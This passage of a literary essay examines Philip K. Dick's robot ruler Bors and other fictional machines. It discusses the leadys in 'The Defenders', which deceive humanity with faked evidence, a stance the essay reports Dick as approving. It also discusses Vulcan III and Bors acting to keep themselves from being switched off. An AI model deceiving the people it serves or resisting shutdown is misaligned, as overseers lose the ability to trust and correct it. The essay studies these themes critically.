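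Silvia also calls Bors "nothing but a mechanical computer", but the story contradicts her. In the opening scene, regaining consciousness hurts so much that he would scream if he had anything to scream with. He is tired but glad to be alive. Later he fears the people around him and despairs at losing what he knows. Dick gives him a richer inner life than he gives Tolby, who mostly fights.

However, a creature can feel a great deal itself without feeling for anyone else. Bors's pain is evidence that he is more than a calculator, but it doesn't show that he has empathy. His concern for the valley is more relevant. In the 1975 essay, a person counts as an android if they are a detached spectator who doesn't care about the fate of others. Bors isn't indifferent in that way, but he seems to care about his people as a whole without being much moved by what happens to any one of them.

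Dick also wrote that a machine acts human when it pauses in its programmed cycle to help somebody. Silvia does receive hospital care, which might count, but Bors also has an obvious reason to keep a prisoner alive for questioning. When he hears that Tolby has escaped, he doesn't pause, and he prepares for one frightened father as he would for an invading army. This fits the 1972 speech, where Dick had said that the android mind repeats one response whether or not it suits the case, and had named "the inability to make exceptions" as perhaps its essence.

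Another definition in that speech is harder to reconcile with the note. Dick says that people become androids when somebody turns them into a means, even for a purpose that is "good" in an abstract sense. He calls this "the greatest evil imaginable" and says that it requires obedience and, above all, predictability. By this standard, Bors has filled the valley with androids. Dick also advises people living under an all-powerful state to "cheat, lie, evade, fake it". Fowler, who has been faking loyalty to Bors, seems to be the only person in the valley who has worked this out for himself.

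Dick may not have had the speech in mind when he wrote a few lines about an old story. But anyone who uses his essays to support Dick's trust in Bors also has to account for this passage, because it condemns the way Bors governs.

### The dying machine

Dick's other reason, that Bors is a form of Christ, depends on Bors's suffering. Lawrence Sutin's biography *Divine Invasions* (1989) follows the note and calls Bors a "Christ-like robot". It groups him with characters in Dick's other stories who suffer from illness, as part of a religious pattern in the fiction.

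The 1972 speech supports Sutin, although Dick doesn't mention Bors in it. He discusses at length the medieval pietà, an image of Mary holding the dead Christ. He sees in Christ's face the exhaustion of someone who had tried every possible way not to die, and he says this struggle made Christ human. He then imagines a pietà of machines, one of them "sick and dying, cradled in the arms of its woman" and sighing about its return to rust. Bors resembles that machine, since he has to fight his way back to consciousness after every repair. If struggling against death can make a creature human, as Dick suggests, then Bors has a claim to being human that doesn't depend on empathy or honesty.

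Bors is harder to see as Isaiah's servant, who silently accepts suffering for the sake of other people. Bors suffers because he is old, complains about it, and calls up an army when his enemies approach. The word "servant" also only partly fits him, since the people he works for look after him and take his orders.

Bors's death resembles the biblical pattern in that it saves his people from the war he was about to start, because the troops go home. But he didn't choose to die for them, and he would have prevented his death if he could have.

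The religious label probably reflects Dick's thinking in 1980 more than in 1953. In his dissertation, Barlow says that Dick turned to serious religious writing in his last years, and mentions a million-word commentary Dick wrote on a mystical experience he had in 1974. With these interests, Dick could easily have looked back at the dying robot and seen Christ, though the robot's pain and failing body were in the story from the start.

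### Bors among Dick's other machines

In the essay "Little Victories", Brian Stableford lists the computerization of political decisions among the recurring anxieties of Dick's early work. Machines threaten the main characters in "Autofac", "Colony" and *Vulcan's Hammer*. Stableford considers Bors an exception, an altruist whose role is "benign", and thinks Dick's attitude to clever machinery was "far more complex than blanket suspicion or hostility".

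Stableford is right about the attitude. "Benign" fairly describes what Bors wants for the valley, but it leaves out Penn, whom Bors's agent killed. Bors is also not the only exception. Barlow notes in the dissertation that Dick would present robots as an asset in one story and as destructive in the next.

The machines in "The Defenders" (January 1953) do people more good than Bors does. Americans and Russians have moved underground during a nuclear war and left robots called leadys to fight it on the surface. The leadys have stopped the war, but they send down faked evidence of destruction so that people will stay below until it is safe. In his 2005 book, Barlow compares this to the "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the good of the ruled. He is surprised that Dick approves of it, and explains that this was "an extremely early story", from before Dick had clarified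 his view of the world. But "The Defenders" came out only six months before Dick's agency received the story about Bors, so Dick's views may not have changed much.

The leadys are a problem for the note because they look like machines and still deceive everyone. If readers trust them anyway, they must have another reason. In *Victimized Victimizers*, Barlow points to how people built them. The leadys can weigh the consequences of their actions, so they stop a senseless war they were ordered to continue. The weapons in "Second Variety" exist only to kill, and they keep killing after it has stopped serving anybody. Whether a machine can weigh consequences seems a better guide to trusting it than whether it looks human. Bors falls between the two, because he can weigh the consequences of a policy but never asks whether the valley should still have a government like his.

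Dick's "To Serve the Master" (1956) raises a different doubt. While crossing a deserted field, a man named Applequist finds a damaged robot in a ravine and helps it repair itself. The guide *To Serve The Master* describes it as the sole survivor of "an ancient war between man and machines". The robot's account of why its kind was destroyed is disputed. Applequist can see that he is talking to a robot, but this doesn't tell him whether to believe its history. Silvia is in a similar position when Bors tells her about the revolt.

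In *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), governments have handed the big decisions to a computer, Vulcan III, which eventually starts killing people. Nobody mistakes it for a human being either. Barlow says that Vulcan III and its predecessor have come alive, meaning that they have developed an interest in their own survival "and the paranoia that goes with it". Bors has both traits, but he still wants to protect the people he governs.

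One of the novel's characters defends his faith in the computer by pointing out that everyone who reads a gauge or rides in a car puts faith in a machine. He is right that people can't avoid trusting machines, but Bors, unlike a gauge, cares very much whether he is switched off. His subjects therefore needed a way to tell whether he was protecting them or himself, and knowing that he was a robot didn't give them one.
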